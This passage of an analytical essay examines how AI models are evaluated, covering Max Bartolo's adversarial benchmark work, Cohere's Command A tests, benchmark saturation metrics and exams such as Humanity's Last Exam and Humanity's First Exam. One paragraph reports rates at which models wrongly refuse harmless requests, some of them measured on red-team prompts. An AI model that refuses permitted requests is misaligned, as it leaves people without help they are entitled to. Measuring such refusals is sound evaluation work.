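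Atla, a company that trains model judges, launched Judge Arena in November 2024 to make that comparison by public vote, and credited Chatbot Arena as the inspiration. Visitors compared the verdicts of two judges and voted for the better one. Bartolo's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, lists the article that introduced Judge Arena, on which he was the fourth of eight authors. He therefore helped present a ranking based on the kind of human choice he had criticised a year earlier. This is consistent with his view that human evaluation is useful but imperfect. However, a confidently written verdict could presumably sway voters just as a confident answer does.

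With eleven others, Bartolo also co-wrote *Atla Selene Mini* (Alexandru, Calvi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a judge model made by Atla. In January 2025 an early version ranked first of 26 on Judge Arena, a public-vote leaderboard that Atla also ran. *Atla Selene Mini* describes that result as preliminary. The judge also did well on tests that were not public votes, including RewardBench, where it scored higher than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Voting on Judge Arena has since ended, and the site now shows only the final ranking.

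## Whether the argument holds for today's models

Today's general-purpose models write their own answers, often at length, so counting shared words no longer shows whether a question has fooled them. Deciding that now depends on the kind of judgement that Hosking and colleagues found unreliable.

### Bartolo's later talks and papers

In his Edinburgh abstract of April 2024, Bartolo still described adversarial collection mainly as a source of training data. He wrote that it makes models more robust to adversarial questions and to material from outside their training domain. The claim about outside material is stronger than the evidence, because the 2021 experiments gave conflicting results on it. He mentions large language models only in the title and the last sentence, where he promises ideas about using the method to develop them.

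The March 2025 interview covered much more than reading tests. According to Metacast, about 18 minutes were on human feedback, including how well people check facts and how culture affects models. Adversarial examples and Dynabench took about 17 minutes, with Dynabench starting at 41:54. A segment of just over a minute at 51:15 covered testing capabilities in a hierarchy, and another at 1:05:18 covered reasoning and benchmark standards. References for the later part include GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the ARC puzzles.

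Bartolo also worked on an alternative to the single quality score. A paper listed on his ACL Anthology page covers reward models, which predict human ratings and guide a language model's training. He and his co-authors trained these reward models with machine-written critiques of each response's correctness, style and instruction following. The critiques improved the reward models and reduced the need for human ratings. This approach follows from his 2023 criticism, though it replaces some of the raters' judgement with a model's.

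### How Cohere tested Command A

Bartolo led the post-training team for the series of Cohere models that includes Command A. The 2025 paper *Command A* takes its headline results from ten public benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). None of the ten relies on people writing new questions to beat the latest models. Command A and seven rivals scored between 85.2% and 89.5% on MMLU and between 48.6% and 65.0% on GPQA.

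Cohere acknowledged that academic benchmarks suffer from saturation and may not match real-world performance. It also warned that irrelevant factors can sway human ratings. It cited the Dynabench, human feedback and PRISM papers in support, all of which Bartolo co-wrote. But Cohere kept the fixed tests and added business tasks and human comparisons.

The human comparisons followed some of Hosking and colleagues' advice. Specially trained annotators, who didn't know which model wrote each response, assessed accuracy, instruction following and style. In a multilingual comparison, annotators favoured Command A over DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, in eight of nine languages. That comparison used only 100 prompts per language, so chance could easily shift a win rate by five percentage points.

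Cohere also used human preference to help decide when training was finished. In a last "polishing" phase meant to improve the model's writing style, it alternated between training methods until preference stopped rising. Hosking and colleagues suspected that style can hide factual errors, so a plateau in preference is poor evidence that a model is as accurate as it can be.

Cohere came closest to dynamic testing when it measured how often models refuse harmless requests. It considered XSTest, the public test for this, saturated, so it added prompts that red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, had used against its earlier model, Command R+ Refresh. On XSTest, Command A looked much better than that model, wrongly refusing 1.1% of requests compared with 4.8%. On the new prompts it did slightly worse, at 7.1% compared with 5.3%. The second difference may be noise, but the new prompts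 gave Cohere a reason to doubt the improvement that had looked clear on XSTest.

### What became of Dynabench

MLCommons took over Dynabench, and researchers adapted the platform for other projects, including PRISM. Dynabench also hosted DataPerf, a set of challenges that compare datasets and ways of choosing data. DataPerf is among the interview's references on benchmark platforms.

Google DeepMind has also taken up the idea behind Dynabench. When it launched a test of easy questions in November 2026, it offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The contest was to last three weeks, whereas Kiela and colleagues wanted people to keep writing questions for as long as models kept improving.

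### Whether fixed tests wear out

Akhtar and Reuel give the most systematic evidence on this, in their study of 60 benchmarks. Their saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, or how much chance would typically shift it. S is 1 if the five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached 0.7, 14 reached 0.9.

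The index readily rates a test as saturated because its formula uses √n in place of the number of questions, n. Akhtar and Reuel did this to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. The formula uses 100 questions, so the index is about 0.74, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the gap is more than five standard errors and the index is practically zero.

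The figure of 29 is therefore not very reliable. When Akhtar and Reuel used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, on a scale from very low to very high. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is more useful for comparing kinds of test. The formula also ignores how close scores are to the ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 could have stagnated below it.

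Older benchmarks were only modestly more likely to be saturated. The share was 42.9% for those under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included other benchmark properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The figure for young benchmarks is perhaps more worrying, since it suggests that many tests stop separating the best models within two years.

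Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated despite long use. But expert-written benchmarks and the others differed in age overall, so it is hard to isolate the benefit of expertise. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no measurable difference. Neither did keeping the test questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

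Even when a benchmark has clearly worn out, that need not be bad news. Akhtar and Reuel point out that a valid test may saturate because models have mastered the task. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the research group's benchmark developers explain why they find saturation less alarming than it seems and discuss how AI can help make new tests faster. If new tests become cheap, the main problem with wear is the expense of replacing old ones. Epoch AI also has a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, whose answers could not have leaked in advance.

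SimpleBench shows how quickly a claim that humans outperform models can become outdated. The benchmark is a fixed set of more than 200 questions, including many trick questions. Its website used to state that ordinary people outperformed every model tested. The human score was 83.7%, based on nine participants, and the best model listed in that statement scored 81.9%. The claim is now crossed out on the site.

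### Whether adversarial selection prevents saturation

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of expert-written academic questions. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, so the first scores were low. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1.

The organisers then froze the questions, and scores rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been 8% less than two years earlier.

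Some of the rise from 8% to 74% would have happened without any progress, just as BERT's score on the questions written to defeat it rose by about 19 points after retraining alone. An effect of that size would still leave most of the rise unexplained. The use of tools also makes the latest score harder to compare with the first ones.

DROP is an older example of the same pattern. Dua and colleagues built this reading test in 2019, with questions that often require counting or arithmetic, and accepted only questions that BiDAF had failed to answer. Six years later, Cohere reported 91.1% for Command A and 89.5% for GPT-4o. These aren't F1 scores, because Cohere had a panel of language models compare each answer with the reference, but they leave little room for improvement on the test.

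Both tests count against the idea that screening questions once will keep a benchmark hard. They don't count against Dynabench's proposal to keep renewing benchmarks, though renewal would now take a lot of work. When the best model scored 8%, it would have failed almost any new question of the same difficulty. With a model that scores 74%, an expert would have to write about four questions to get one that the model fails, and other experts would still have to check the answer.

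### Whether robustness comes with ability

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust simply by getting better at a task, which would reduce the need for tests designed to make them fail. They took 100 examples from each of six datasets and presented each to nine models in 24 ways, for instance by paraphrasing it, adding noise or changing the worked examples in the prompt. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

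Accuracy and consistency are inevitably connected, since a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. But the models were more consistent than their accuracy alone would explain. On IMDB, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, they scored between 95% and 97%. A model with an independent 96% chance of being right each time would get all 24 versions right for only about 38% of reviews. The real models answered consistently for 81% to 94%. Their errors must have been concentrated in a minority of difficult reviews, while the presentation of an easy review rarely changed the answer.

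Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, but one of their own results is a reason for caution. Two OpenAI models were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on only 56%. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would have missed this difference. The study also covered only classification tasks and left out closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

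*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The text and image questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them several times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. The most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Among the weaker models, consistency fell as low as 18.6%.

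The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Models with 95% to 97% accuracy on IMDB were consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews, and the five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* were consistently right on 80.5% to 92.4% of groups. The measures differ, but in both cases a model that looks nearly perfect is still inconsistent on a noticeable share of easy items. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the models' consistency with what chance would produce and find it impressive, while Kelly and colleagues compare it with the perfect consistency people expect on elementary tasks. A few inconsistencies are probably acceptable in a model that sorts film reviews, but not in one that reads medicine labels.

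The drop from about 97% to 86% could occur without a separate defect called unreliability. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built on a measure from Taubench, a simulated customer-service test that Cohere had also used. On that test, Command A completed 60.0% of retail tasks on a single try and 40.4% on all four of four tries. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each independent try, the second figure would have been 13%, so Command A must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. That fits Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that robustness depends mostly on competence at the particular task.

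*Humanity's First Exam* also selected its questions adversarially. At least one of five models had to fail the first question in each group at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. Using five models follows the advice in *Beat the AI*, but because of this selection, the 86% figure doesn't measure how reliable the models are on easy questions in general.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) is a useful check because it established, independently of how models performed, that people could answer its questions. Its 2,876 short-answer questions test skills such as reading text in images and tracking objects. The paper reports that models have consistent weaknesses on these tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Adversarial selection probably doesn't explain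 these weaknesses, but they concern images, which Bartolo's reading experiments did not test.
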